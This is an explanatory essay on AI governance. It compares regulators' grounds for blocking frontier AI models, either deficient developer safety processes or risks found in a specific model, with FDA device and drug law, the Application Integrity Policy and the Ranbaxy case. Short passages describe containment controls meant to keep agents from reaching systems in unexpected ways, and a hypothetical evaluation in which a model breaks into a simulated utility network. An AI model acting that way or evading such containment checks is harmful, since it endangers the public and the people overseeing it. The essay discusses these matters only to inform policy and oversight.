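# Deficient safety processes or model-specific risk: the grounds on which a regulator may withhold approval of AI models

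## The model and the developer's safety process: two things a regulator can judge

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few companies can build them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count five to ten in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a system. Some governments have, or want, the power to keep such a model off the market. The European Commission has a power of this sort under the EU AI Act, and negotiators in the US Senate wanted one for the federal government in September 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

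A law that lets a regulator withhold approval of an AI model must also name the grounds for doing so. It might require the regulator to show that the model is dangerous, or only that the developer's process for testing, safeguarding and governing its models is deficient, regardless of what is known about the model itself. Regulators of medical devices, drugs, meat, nuclear plants, aircraft and banks have all faced a version of this choice.

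Suppose a developer releases model A and announces that an outside evaluator has checked it. The regulator later learns that the evaluator had four working days, saw an early version rather than the released one, and got no reply to half its questions. By then the developer has finished its next model, B, and wants to release it within the month. Nobody has found anything wrong with B, and no test has shown that it can run a cyberattack or help someone make a pathogen, or that its safeguards fail. May the regulator block B?

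The developer's lawyer will argue that the complaint concerns model A, and that model B is a different product. The regulator's lawyer will answer that the same people, with the same habits, are about to vouch for B, and that a proper evaluation is where one would expect to discover a danger in B. Both arguments have merit, and which one wins depends on how the law words the ground for withholding approval.

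### Products, processes and companies

An authority can approve a product, a production process or a company. Aircraft types, drugs and medical devices are familiar examples of product approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes adapting the US Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft scheme to AI. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments on that product.

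A regulator can approve a process, such as a factory's quality controls or a plan for running trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does some of this alongside its product approvals. It approves developers' testing protocols and can inspect drug companies' data, processes and systems at will, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes. A regulator can also approve a company, as when it grants a bank a charter based on the bank's finances and management rather than on any one loan.

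However, a regulator can refuse a product because of a fault in the process behind it. In the hypothetical case, the proposed reason for blocking B is how the developer arranges its evaluations.

A drug case from 1937, which *Certified Safe* recounts, shows how far apart the two kinds of evidence can lie. The control laboratory of S.E. Massengill, a US drug company, cleared a liquid form of the strep drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It did not test for toxicity. That was a process deficiency, and an inspector could have spotted it on the day the laboratory signed off, without opening a bottle. The finding about the product came only after 633 crates had gone out and doctors had reported deaths, when a laboratory of the American Medical Association found that the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died.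 (The laboratory presumably cleared other products with the same checks, and most of them presumably poisoned nobody. A rule against selling anything it had cleared would have stopped those too.)

### Approval, suspension and fines

How much a regulator has to prove also depends on which power it is using.

Where a product needs approval before release, the developer usually carries the burden of proof, so inconclusive evidence counts against release. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls this a core feature of the FDA's system and recommended it for AI. Under such a rule, the regulator could refuse B because the developer has not shown it to be safe, without claiming that it is dangerous. The regulator would cite the thin evaluation as a reason to distrust the developer's evidence.

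The scheme in *Certified Safe* raises questions about process even earlier. Before training a large model, a firm would need an authorisation covering the model's details, a timeline, estimates of how its capabilities will grow, and proof that agreed safety and security measures are in place. A firm with poor security would therefore be refused before there was a model to test. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the firm would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the firm would run the experiments, the results would be checked, and, if they were satisfactory, the firm would receive a deployment card setting out the conditions of lawful use. *Certified Safe* names the design of reliable experiments as one of the main obstacles to its plan. The less a regulator can trust tests of the model, the more it will rely on the quality of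 the developer's process.

As of early December 2026, US federal law has no general requirement that frontier models be approved. Section 3(c) of the president's June order on AI security states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Proposals for mandatory evaluation before release have not become law (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*), and in November a co-author of one leading House bill was still reworking it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

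The order sets up a voluntary review in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and points out that the administration has not published the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that major developers could decline to take part.

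Suspension after release is different because customers have built on the model, it stays available unless someone acts, and the regulator has to justify acting. The grounds that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed for restricting, suspending or retiring a model suit this situation because they are mostly facts about a model in use. They include harmful impacts, misuse, and security vulnerabilities, including leaks. Suspending a model over a late audit report would disrupt everyone who relies on it for a fault that the developer might fix in a week. Existing laws not written for AI can also supply grounds for suspension. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, as *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts.

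A fine punishes the developer's breach but does not change whether the model can be sold. If a developer promised five tests and ran three, the regulator can fine it without proving that the other two would have found anything. The FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill, would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), or up to $365 million a year for a single continuing violation. If a year of sales is worth much more than that, the developer can treat the fine as the price of skipping tests.

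### The one-step and two-step tests

Under a one-step test, a regulator may withhold approval because of a process deficiency alone. Once it has established that the developer's evaluations are inadequate, it may block B.

Under a two-step test, the regulator must establish the deficiency and then connect it to a risk from the product it wants to block. The test's effect depends on how strong this link must be. A law might require only that the deficiency be "reasonably related" to the product, or it might require a "substantial likelihood" of harm. For B, a weak link would be that the same evaluator checked it on the same poor terms. A stronger link would be that the tests cut short for A concerned cyberattacks, and that B is much better at programming than A. If the law requires proof that B can actually cause serious harm, the process deficiency adds almost nothing to the regulator's case,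 which has to rest on the model itself.

A developer's safety process may be sound or deficient, and its model may be safe or dangerous, which gives four combinations. The table applies when the regulator has no other ground for blocking the model.

| Developer's process | Model | One-step test | Two-step test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Safe | Release | Release |
| Sound | Dangerous | Release | Release |
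| Deficient | Safe | Block | Release, unless a weak link is enough |
| Deficient | Dangerous | Block | Block if the regulator can show the link, otherwise release |

The two tests give different results only when the developer's safety process is deficient. Under the one-step test, no model from such a developer reaches the market, whether it is safe or dangerous. Under the two-step test, a safe model usually does, and so does a dangerous one if the regulator cannot show the link in time. The weaker the link that the law accepts, the smaller the difference between the tests.

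Neither test stops a dangerous model from a careful developer, since both begin with a deficiency. Good tests miss things. A legislature that wants to cover this case has to add a separate power that rests on danger alone, and it can set the bar for that power badly too. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that critics of a draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers thought its bar for blocking a dangerous model so high that no one would ever use the power. (Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft.)

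When the regulator makes its decision, it knows that the developer's safety process is deficient, but it knows little about the model and can't tell whether it is dangerous. The one-step test will delay some harmless models, while the two-step test will let some dangerous ones through. The two-step test is also awkward to apply because a developer that tests badly produces little evidence that anyone could use against its model. The choice between the tests depends heavily on how often careless developers make dangerous models, which is a question of fact.

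The one-step test, read literally, would let a regulator block a model over a missing signature. A workable version needs a threshold for how serious a deficiency must be, and arguments over that threshold can bring back much of the dispute about risk that the test was meant to avoid.

### What a safety process contains

A frontier developer repeats most of its safety process for every model. It sets the rules for this work in a safety framework, which lists the dangers it tests for, the test results that would call for more protection, and the people who decide on release. California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, and New York's law on frontier models takes effect in January 2027.

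Capability tests check whether a model can do dangerous things, such as break into computer networks or give useful help with a biological weapon. A tester who gives up after a few tries may report that the model lacks an ability that a more patient tester would have found. Safeguards are the protections the developer adds in response: training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for misuse. Security keeps thieves from copying the model, but it also covers matters that have little to do with any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the handling of algorithmic secrets and the watch for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems.

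Containment matters for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. The developer has to decide which networks and accounts an agent can reach, then check that it stays within them. Developers are still working out this part of the process. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the White House and six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord set dates for some of this work. By the end of the month, the companies are to hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways".

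Incident response is how a developer handles failures that its precautions didn't prevent. Somebody has to notice the failure, have the authority to shut the system down, and tell the people affected. California also requires large developers to report critical incidents.

In the invented case, the failure was in outside evaluation. An independent evaluator examines the models, the process, or both. The Ada Lovelace Institute held that, across industries, independent evaluations have consistently proved better than companies' evaluations of themselves. It added the condition that industry fees should fund the regulator, which would then contract the evaluators. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated would have let companies pay their own evaluators. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam.

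A failure in one of these parts does not always affect every model. Weak security on shared servers exposes everything the developer keeps there, including B. A botched biology test of A may have no bearing on B if a different team tested B with a better method. A regulator applying a two-step test would have to determine which kind of failure it has found.

### What a finding about one model looks like

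A model-specific finding identifies a version of a model, the safeguards that were switched on, what the model did, and how that could lead to serious harm. In a hypothetical example, model B, running with the filters its developer intends to ship, broke into a simulated water utility's control network in 9 of 30 attempts, starting from only the utility's public website. The fact that an evaluator had four days with model A is a different kind of evidence, about how much anyone knows about the model.

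The same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that the abilities and risks of current systems come partly from the software around the model ("scaffolding") and the computing power used to run it. A regulator who assesses only the model can therefore miss a danger that appears once someone connects it to tools, or overstate one that safeguards address.

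The same body can judge both the developer's safety process and the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside verifiers would assess whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and protections are good enough, and would have 72 hours to refer any model they find poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Systemic risk, and the regulation of companies

People sometimes call a process deficiency "systemic", meaning that it runs through everything a company makes. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" for something else: a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and able to spread at scale. A model can carry systemic risk in this sense although its developer does everything properly, and a careless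 developer can make a model too weak to carry any. (The Ada Lovelace Institute has yet another use for the word, for the harm that follows when many businesses depend on a single model.)

Whether a law should regulate companies or models is a separate question from which of the two tests a regulator should apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan help to separate the questions by distinguishing what triggers a law from what the law then requires. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that never became law, had a model-based trigger, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Critics objected that falling computing costs would bring ever more ordinary models under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or computing power. They also want the requirements to focus on the developer's procedures and activities, with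 rules about model properties in a supporting role.

Whether a law's trigger is the model or the company does not determine what a regulator must prove before it blocks a model. SB 1047 had a model-based trigger, but much of what it required was procedural, including safety plans and reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. A law with a company-based trigger could use a two-step test that requires the regulator to connect a developer's failings to each model it wants to block.

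## Medical devices: a two-step test written into US law

Since 1997, US law has applied a two-step test when the FDA is reviewing a new medical device and finds that the factory breaks the manufacturing rules. For the riskiest devices, the FDA needs to prove much less before it can refuse.

### Two routes to market

Until 1976, a company could sell a medical device in the United States without showing it to the FDA first. The agency could act only against devices already on sale. According to *FDA Regulatory Programs* (Kahan, 1996), a government committee linked devices to 10,000 injuries over ten years, 751 of them fatal. Heart valves accounted for 512 of the deaths. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices into three classes.

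The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* sorts medical devices into three classes. A Class I device needs only "general controls", the rules for devices in general, including those on manufacturing and reporting injuries. A Class II device also needs special controls, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. A device belongs in Class III if it supports life, matters greatly to health or could pose an unreasonable risk, and there is too little information to conclude that general and special controls would suffice.

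Class III devices normally need premarket approval. The manufacturer has to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical studies. Kahan puts the average review at 337 days in 1987 and 840 days in 1994.

Most other devices that need review go through section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer files a notification arguing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. They must also have the same technological characteristics, unless the manufacturer shows that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. In the mid-1990s, companies filed about 5,000 of these notifications a year, and by Kahan's account the FDA cleared 98% of the devices.

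On either route the manufacturer carries the burden of proof (Congressional Research Service, 2009), and the law's default also favours the FDA. A new device starts in Class III and stays there unless the agency finds it equivalent to a Class I or II device or classifies it lower on request. If the FDA never answers a 510(k), the device stays in Class III, and the company can't lawfully sell it without premarket approval. In 2026 the FDA told the maker of BlephEx, a powered sponge for cleaning eyelids, that the product was unlawful because the company had no such approval.

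### The rule in section 513(f)(5)

The FDA can keep a device off the market by not issuing a decision, so Congress limited the reasons for which it may withhold one. Under section 513(f)(5) of the Act (21 USC 360c(f)(5)), the agency may not withhold its decision because a company has broken a provision "unrelated to a substantial equivalence decision", including when it finds that the factory making the device violates the manufacturing rules. The one exception is when the FDA finds a "substantial likelihood" that the manufacturing failure "will potentially present a serious risk to human health".

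The manufacturer has to prove equivalence, but not that its factory follows the rules. To use the exception, the FDA must find both that the factory breaks the rules and that the failure is dangerous enough. If the evidence of danger is inconclusive, the FDA can't use the exception and must decide the 510(k) on its merits. Congress prescribed no hearing and no standard of evidence for the finding of danger. It required more procedure elsewhere in the same section, where only the head of the FDA's device unit may require a label to warn about an unlisted use, and must put the determination in writing.

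The word "potentially" makes the "substantial likelihood" standard easier to meet. The FDA has to show only that the failure is substantially likely to create a possibility of serious harm, not that patients will probably be hurt. If a faulty steriliser would infect one patient in 5,000, the FDA could reasonably make this finding, even though no particular patient is likely to fall ill. It could not do so over an unsigned training record. The wording is little help in cases between these two, such as a supplier that nobody has ever audited.

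The section doesn't define "serious risk" either. The test for Class III refers to an "unreasonable" risk, which suggests weighing the risk against the device's benefits. A "serious" risk seems to require no such weighing, so the danger from a factory would count against a device however useful the device was.

The wording leaves open whether the risk must come from the device under review. The factory must be the one that makes that device, but the risk is tied to the failure to comply, with no mention of the device. Suppose a plant makes sterile catheters and ordinary thermometers, its steriliser is faulty, and the FDA is reviewing a new thermometer. On a literal reading, the agency could hold back the thermometer because the failure presents a serious risk to people who use the catheters. A narrower reading would require a risk from the thermometer itself. This fits the rule's purpose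 better, since it keeps the FDA from holding back an unrelated device to put pressure on the manufacturer, but the text doesn't require it.

The rule applies only to breaches "unrelated" to equivalence. If a company fakes the test results in its 510(k), that breach bears directly on equivalence, so the FDA can rely on it without proving any risk to health. The exception for serious risks refers only to the manufacturing regulations, and a company that fails to report injuries has broken a different part of the Act. Read literally, the rule would not let the FDA hold back a clearance over that failure, however dangerous it was, unless the missing reports bore on equivalence.

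In one situation, the Act does let a manufacturing failure in an old device affect the review of a new one. A company cannot use a predicate that a court has found to be adulterated, a legal term that covers devices made in breach of the manufacturing rules. An FDA inspection report alone does not disqualify a predicate.

### How the rule arose

In the first years of the 510(k) system, a company could start selling a device if the FDA had not objected within 90 days. According to the trade magazine MD&DI, one device reached the market on the 91st day, and the FDA's objection did not go out until the 96th. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 required companies to get an order from the FDA before selling, so from then on a delay at the agency kept a device off the market.

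In the early 1990s, the FDA began to hold back clearances from firms with poor inspections, under a practice known as the reference list. This was close to a one-step test, since a poor inspection was enough. Industry objected, and the objection has some force, because the FDA is supposed to use a 510(k) to decide whether a device matches its predicate, and a finding about a factory's paperwork may be irrelevant to that.

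Device companies also complained about slow reviews and unpredictable enforcement. Average review time for a 510(k) peaked at 184 days in 1994, according to MD&DI's *Rare Harmony Marks FDA Reform Bills on Hill*. Kahan blames much of the slowdown on David Kessler, who became FDA commissioner in 1990. In 1991 the agency replaced its two kinds of notice with a single warning letter, which did not reveal whether the FDA would take further action. Kahan writes that Kessler wanted enforcement to be unpredictable.

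Kahan's account is sympathetic to industry, but he reports that an FDA committee reviewed a sample of applications in 1993 and found numerous deficiencies in how companies had designed, run and analysed their clinical trials. The agency then asked for better trials, which took longer. So the reference list was one of several causes of delay, and the average review times can't show how much of the delay it caused.

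By the time Congress acted, the backlog of 510(k)s had disappeared, midway through fiscal 1996, and the average review had fallen to 98 days in fiscal 1997. But *Senate Report 105-43*, from the summer of 1997, was still pessimistic. It cited the FDA's own budget forecast that the share of 510(k)s decided within 90 days would drop from 59% to 40%.

Section 206(b) of the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act, which President Clinton signed on 21 November 1997, added the rule in 513(f)(5). Industry was pleased, and MD&DI's *Device Industry Wins Big in FDA Reform* (1998) claimed that the Act dealt with every cogent complaint companies had made since the campaign began.

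Other parts of the Act help to explain the rule on factories. According to the FDA's summary, Congress directed the agency to concentrate on the devices that pose the greatest risk or offer the most significant benefits. Congress also exempted many Class I devices from 510(k) altogether. The FDA may now request only the data it needs to decide whether a device with different technology is equivalent. The Senate committee wanted a similar limit for product claims, and wrote that the proposed labelling should determine a device's intended use. The factory rule likewise limits the FDA to comparing the device with its predicate.

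### "Reasonably related" violations and premarket approval

Congress did not extend the two-step test to premarket approval. Under section 515(d)(2) of the Act, the FDA must refuse approval if the methods, facilities or controls used to make the device do not conform to the manufacturing rules. This test has one step, although the failure must concern the manufacture of the device in the application.

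The FDA often announces this consequence in a warning letter, before a company has applied for approval. A warning letter is a formal notice that the agency believes a company has broken the law and expects it to correct the problem. Letters about violations of manufacturing rules commonly state that the FDA will not approve applications for Class III devices to which the violations are "reasonably related" until the company has corrected them.

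"Reasonably related" connects the violation to a product, while "substantial likelihood" connects it to harm. Suppose a company has never checked whether its soldering process makes reliable joints, and uses it in both a pacemaker (Class III) and a digital thermometer. The violation is related to both devices. The FDA can refuse to approve the pacemaker without testing any joints. To hold back the thermometer, it would have to find a substantial likelihood that the violation could seriously endanger health, and the risk from a thermometer that stops working may not meet that standard.

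If the company also makes a plastic implant with no soldered parts, the soldering failure alone gives the FDA little reason to withhold approval of that implant, even though the implant is in Class III. The phrase "reasonably related" therefore limits the agency somewhat. But if the company never investigates complaints about anything it sells, that violation is arguably related to every device it makes.

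### A warning letter from June 2026

On 15 June 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to the maker of a smart bassinet. The agency had authorised the bassinet in March 2023 as the first sleep system of its kind, a Class II device for home use with sleep sacks in three sizes. According to *All the Small Things*, the law firm AGG's account of the case, the FDA found that the company had added two more sack sizes and a hospital bundle without submitting the required premarket notifications. The agency also cited failures in the company's quality system, including its handling of complaints.

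Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the FDA had posted twelve device warning letters from April to June, and that the most common allegation in them was a lack of clearance or approval. A company can often answer that allegation by filing the missing paperwork. If the bassinet maker now files a 510(k) for the two new sacks, with the original bassinet as the predicate, what could the FDA do with its finding about complaints?

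It could not simply put the 510(k) aside until the company had fixed its complaint system. Section 513(f)(5) forbids that unless the agency makes the finding of serious risk. The sentence about "reasonably related" violations would not help either, since it concerns Class III devices and the bassinet is in Class II. The FDA could, however, ask whether the new sacks hold an infant as safely as the old ones, because that bears on equivalence. (The hospital bundle has an extra difficulty. Equivalent devices must have the same intended use, and the FDA authorised the original for the home.)

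Suppose further that parents had complained of infants slipping down inside the sacks. Repeated complaints might support a finding of serious risk, and the FDA could also use them to question equivalence. But the agency has just found that the company handles complaints badly. The reports might be incomplete, misclassified or uninvestigated, which would make them weak evidence for either purpose.

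The US manufacturing rules changed on 2 February 2026, when the Quality Management System Regulation took effect. The regulation is based on ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for companies that make medical devices. One effect is more attention to risk management, since clause 7.1 of the standard requires a company to document how it manages risk as it turns a design into a finished product.

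Inspectors often cite that clause. FDA Law Blog's *The QMSR is Here* reports that risk management accounts for more than 20% of all citations on Form 483, the record of problems that inspectors give a company after an inspection. The first warning letter that the FDA posted under the new rule, dated 27 May 2026, went to Linemaster Switch Corporation. The agency alleged five violations, including a failure to document a process for managing risk. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists two further letters under the new rule, to Koven Technologies and Nipro Renal Solutions, and both cite the same clause. Companies that the FDA inspected before February must still meet the new rule in any corrections they propose or make from then on.

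The new regulation changes what counts as a manufacturing failure, but section 513(f)(5) still requires the same link to harm. The FDA may now find that link easier to prove in some cases, because a company that manages risk properly will have written down what could go wrong with a device and how bad it would be. An inspector who finds a broken control can then look up the hazard it was meant to prevent. Linemaster, however, allegedly never documented a process for managing risk. If so, it may have missed a hazard, but an inspector couldn't tell from the missing process alone which hazard it missed, or whether there was one.

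### Clearing a device from a bad factory

A lower-risk device gets more protection from a bad inspection than a pacemaker does, partly because it is likely to do less harm. A faulty thermometer usually does limited damage if the FDA wrongly clears it, while a faulty pacemaker can kill. Patients and the company also lose out if the FDA wrongly holds back a safe thermometer.

The number of filings also matters. In fiscal 1997, the FDA approved 48 premarket applications, while companies were filing roughly a hundred times as many 510(k)s. A rule that made every clearance depend on the state of the factory would have tied thousands of minor products to the inspection timetable. A company with one bad plant might have had to wait for another inspection before selling a slightly altered tube.

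A 510(k) device also resembles a predicate device already in use. If doctors have used the predicate for ten years without trouble, the FDA has some evidence about the new device that does not depend on the manufacturer's honesty or competence. A novel Class III device may have no such history, so the agency must rely more on the company's own studies and on its ability to make each unit like the ones it tested.

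This last argument is weak because a predicate's good record is evidence about its design, not about how the new device is made. Another company may have made the predicate in a better factory. A copy of a safe syringe is not safe if the new manufacturer fails to sterilise it, and comparing the two designs will not reveal the problem. The device classes also assume good manufacturing. The law puts a device in Class I because general controls are enough to make it reasonably safe, and those controls include the manufacturing rules. If a company ignores those rules, part of the reason for treating its device as low-risk no longer holds.

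The FDA can still act against the factory by sending a warning letter or asking a court to seize products or stop production. Selling a device made in breach of the manufacturing rules is illegal even after clearance, much as it is for a drug. The agency may therefore have to clear a device and then pursue the company for selling it. Kahan observed in 1996 that the FDA usually preferred warnings to lawsuits, and warnings take time. The company BlephEx sent the agency six written responses between December 2025 and the end of May 2026, and the FDA still went on to allege violations. That dispute concerned a missing approval, but a dispute about a factory can also run for months while the product is on sale.

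Section 513(f)(5) does the most harm when a factory with poor manufacturing practices also keeps poor records. The FDA learns about injuries largely from manufacturers. In fiscal 1995, according to Kahan, it received 87,884 reports from manufacturers and about 11,000 from hospitals, distributors, health professionals and the public combined. The 1997 Act then ended the distributors' duty to report. If a manufacturer is careless with complaints, the agency may have few other ways to discover a pattern of harm. A broken steriliser is easier to deal with, because an inspector can see the fault and explain how it could infect a patient.

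Requiring a link between the violation and a danger is reasonable for a simple device with an obvious way of failing, since the FDA can usually work out the danger from the violation. The requirement is harder to defend when the violation is a failure to look for danger. The company may then receive clearance partly because it has not collected the evidence that would have justified a refusal.

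## Drugs and meat: products unlawful because of how they were made

The FDA can refuse a new drug because of the factory alone, without the finding of serious risk that the device statute requires. An approved drug made under poor manufacturing practices is also illegal to sell, even if the drug itself has no defect. US meat law has a similar rule, but in 2001 a federal appeals court limited how the Department of Agriculture could prove that a plant had broken it.

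### Adulteration by process

The U.S. Code's *Adulterated drugs and devices* treats a drug as adulterated if it contains a "filthy, putrid, or decomposed substance", or if it was prepared in insanitary conditions that may have contaminated it. On the second ground, the FDA has to show the conditions and how they could have contaminated the drug, but not that they did.

Section 351(a)(2)(B) requires less. A drug is adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it do not conform to current good manufacturing practice, the FDA's rules for running a drug factory, which cover equipment, training, testing and much else. According to the U.S. Code, these rules are meant to ensure that a drug is safe and has the identity, strength, quality and purity its maker claims. But the FDA does not have to show that a particular drug is unsafe or fails to match those claims. Under the U.S.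 Code's *Prohibited acts*, shipping an adulterated drug across state lines is illegal.

Suppose a company makes 2 million tablets in a plant where nobody has calibrated the scales that weigh the active ingredient. It tests 100 tablets, and each contains the right dose. The whole batch still counts as adulterated, and selling it is unlawful.

The rule is reasonable because testing a small sample reveals little about a batch. To show why testing alone can't ensure quality, the FDA gives the example of a manufacturer that might test 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, since testing destroys them and patients need the rest. If one tablet in a thousand has the wrong dose, the batch contains 2,000 bad tablets, and a random sample of 100 will miss all of them about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). For a 95% chance of catching even one, the company would have to test about 3,000.

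Testing larger samples would not reveal a danger that nobody tests for. In 1937 Massengill's laboratory checked its medicine's flavour but did not test it for poison. A test on the day of release also can't show how much strength a tablet will lose over a year in a cupboard. Good manufacturing practice gives the FDA some evidence about the tablets that nobody tested, and about what will happen to them later. The evidence is indirect, because a batch can turn out good or bad however well the plant is run.

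### Refusing a new drug because of the factory

The FDA may also refuse to approve a new drug because of how it is made. In the agency's rule on refusals, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), the first reason listed is that the manufacturing methods, facilities and controls are inadequate to preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity, stability and bioavailability (how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream). According to an older manual for the FDA's pre-approval inspections, the agency may approve a drug only if it finds the manufacturing adequate.

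This is close to a one-step test, as with the riskiest medical devices. The failure must concern how the drug in the application is made, but the FDA doesn't have to predict harm to anyone.

Withdrawing a drug's approval over manufacturing problems is harder for the FDA than refusing approval in the first place. *Ranbaxy Laboratories, Ltd. v. Burwell*, a 2015 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out the grounds. The FDA must withdraw approval if it finds the drug unsafe. If it finds the manufacturing inadequate, it may withdraw approval, but only after giving the company written notice, a reasonable time to fix the problem and an opportunity for a hearing. It may suspend approval immediately only if there is an imminent hazard to public health.

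When the FDA reviews a drug and can't approve it in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing what must be fixed. In October 2024, the Swedish company Camurus received one for an injection to treat acromegaly, a disorder caused by too much growth hormone. According to BioWorld, a trade news service, the reason was "facility-related deficiencies" that inspectors had found at the plant where another company made the product. Camurus said the letter raised no concerns about the drug's efficacy or safety. If so, the FDA was satisfied with the trials and withheld approval because of the plant.

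Until recently, outsiders often had to rely on companies' own accounts of these letters. In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 of them in one place, covering applications from 2020 to 2024. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* (2025) reports that 150 of 202 letters involved quality or manufacturing. The FDA later added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly. IntuitionLabs, a vendor to the drug industry, reports that the FDA's database held 458 records by 13 August 2026. It also cites an outside classification of a released batch, in which 58% of the letters raised concerns about facility inspections, 43% about product quality and 28% about clinical evidence.

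These percentages add up to more than 100 because one letter can give several reasons, and many do, according to Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026). The 58% therefore includes drugs that also had other problems, so the share refused over a factory alone must be smaller. The law firm adds that the FDA often redacts manufacturing details heavily, so a reader may learn that an inspection went badly but not what the inspectors saw.

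The first batch is also biased, because every letter in it concerned a product that the FDA later approved (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). A company can repair a factory and apply again, whereas it may never resubmit a drug that failed its trials. The batch therefore probably exaggerates the share of refusals that involve manufacturing.

Still, factory problems are a common reason for refusal. Citeline's *Facility Deficiencies Drive Rising CRL Rates For CDER Biologics* reports an FDA analysis which found that refusals of biologics, drugs made from living cells or organisms, had been rising, and that facility problems were the fastest-growing factor. The analysis attributed this partly to the limits of inspecting a contract plant for one product at a time when it makes several. A plant that passes inspection for one client's drug may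 have a fault that inspectors find only when they return for another's.

### When the FDA stops trusting a company's data

Dishonesty is a broader problem than poor manufacturing because it gives the regulator reason to doubt everything a company has told it, not just the quality of the tablets. The FDA has had a written policy on dishonesty since a scandal in the generic drug industry. The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991) recounts that a House subcommittee began to investigate in July 1988. By the time the FDA issued the policy, four of its employees had taken illegal payments from generic drug companies, and investigators had found that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications.

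The policy, now called the Application Integrity Policy, took effect on 10 September 1991. When a company commits a wrongful act, such as bribery or making an untrue statement of material fact, the FDA investigates how far the wrongdoing spread. If the wrongdoing raises a significant question about the data in some or all of the company's pending applications, the agency ordinarily checks the validity of the data in each one. It generally defers scientific review in the meantime, which under its procedures means using no scientific review resources on an application until it is satisfied that the data are reliable.

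One false statement is not usually enough for the FDA to apply the policy. Its procedures generally call for a "pattern or practice" of misconduct serious enough to put the data in real doubt. The FDA therefore generally has to connect the misconduct to the reliability of the evidence, but not to any danger from a drug. The policy also covers medical devices.

The FDA can prevent a company's applications from being approved by not reviewing them, without having to reject any. To get review resumed, the company ordinarily has to cooperate with investigators, remove the people involved from any authority over FDA matters, and hire outside consultants to look for further wrongdoing. The consultants should send their reports to the FDA and the company at the same time. The company must also commit in writing to a plan for preventing a repeat. The FDA then inspects again and looks for positive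 evidence that the data are reliable.

If the FDA finds that fraud has made the data in an application unreliable, it ordinarily refuses the application, even if the drug might be excellent and the company offers genuine data as a replacement. The company has to file a new application, and a senior executive has to certify that it is true. If companies could replace fraudulent data when they were caught, they would have little to lose by submitting it.

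The FDA has made exceptions for important drugs. According to an FDA letter quoted in the trade publication Pink Sheet, the agency would not generally suspend review of an innovative drug that might have a medically important advantage over existing ones. The agency could review the science while it checked the data, and if the data turned out to be false, it would mainly have wasted its reviewers' time. The FDA still maintains a public *Application Integrity Policy List* of the companies it has notified under that policy.

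### Ranbaxy and the Paonta Sahib plant

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, was subject to almost every part of this system. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, FDA inspectors visited the company's plant at Paonta Sahib in northern India in February 2006. A major problem was stability testing, in which a company stores samples and tests them at intervals to work out how long a drug will last. In a warning letter that June, the FDA said there was "no assurance" that Ranbaxy had tested its samples on schedule.

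The FDA's own tests also found that certain drugs from the plant had lost much of their strength within three to six months of release, well before their expiry dates. Until Ranbaxy corrected the problems, the FDA office that wrote the letter would recommend withholding approval of any new application that named Paonta Sahib as the manufacturer of the finished drug. This applied whether or not the drug had lost strength in the FDA's tests.

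Ranbaxy hired a consulting firm, PAREXEL, to audit its stability data, and then resisted handing over the reports. It argued that employees would be less candid with auditors if the regulator would read what they said. The FDA replied that it routinely reviewed outside audits. Ranbaxy's argument has some merit, since a company that fears disclosure may stop looking for problems. But Ranbaxy was asking the FDA to lift the hold on the basis of an audit it would not fully disclose.

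Inspectors returned in March 2008 and found more problems, including an employee who had signed for operations that took place in his absence. In September the agency sent another warning letter and barred drugs made at Paonta Sahib from entering the United States.

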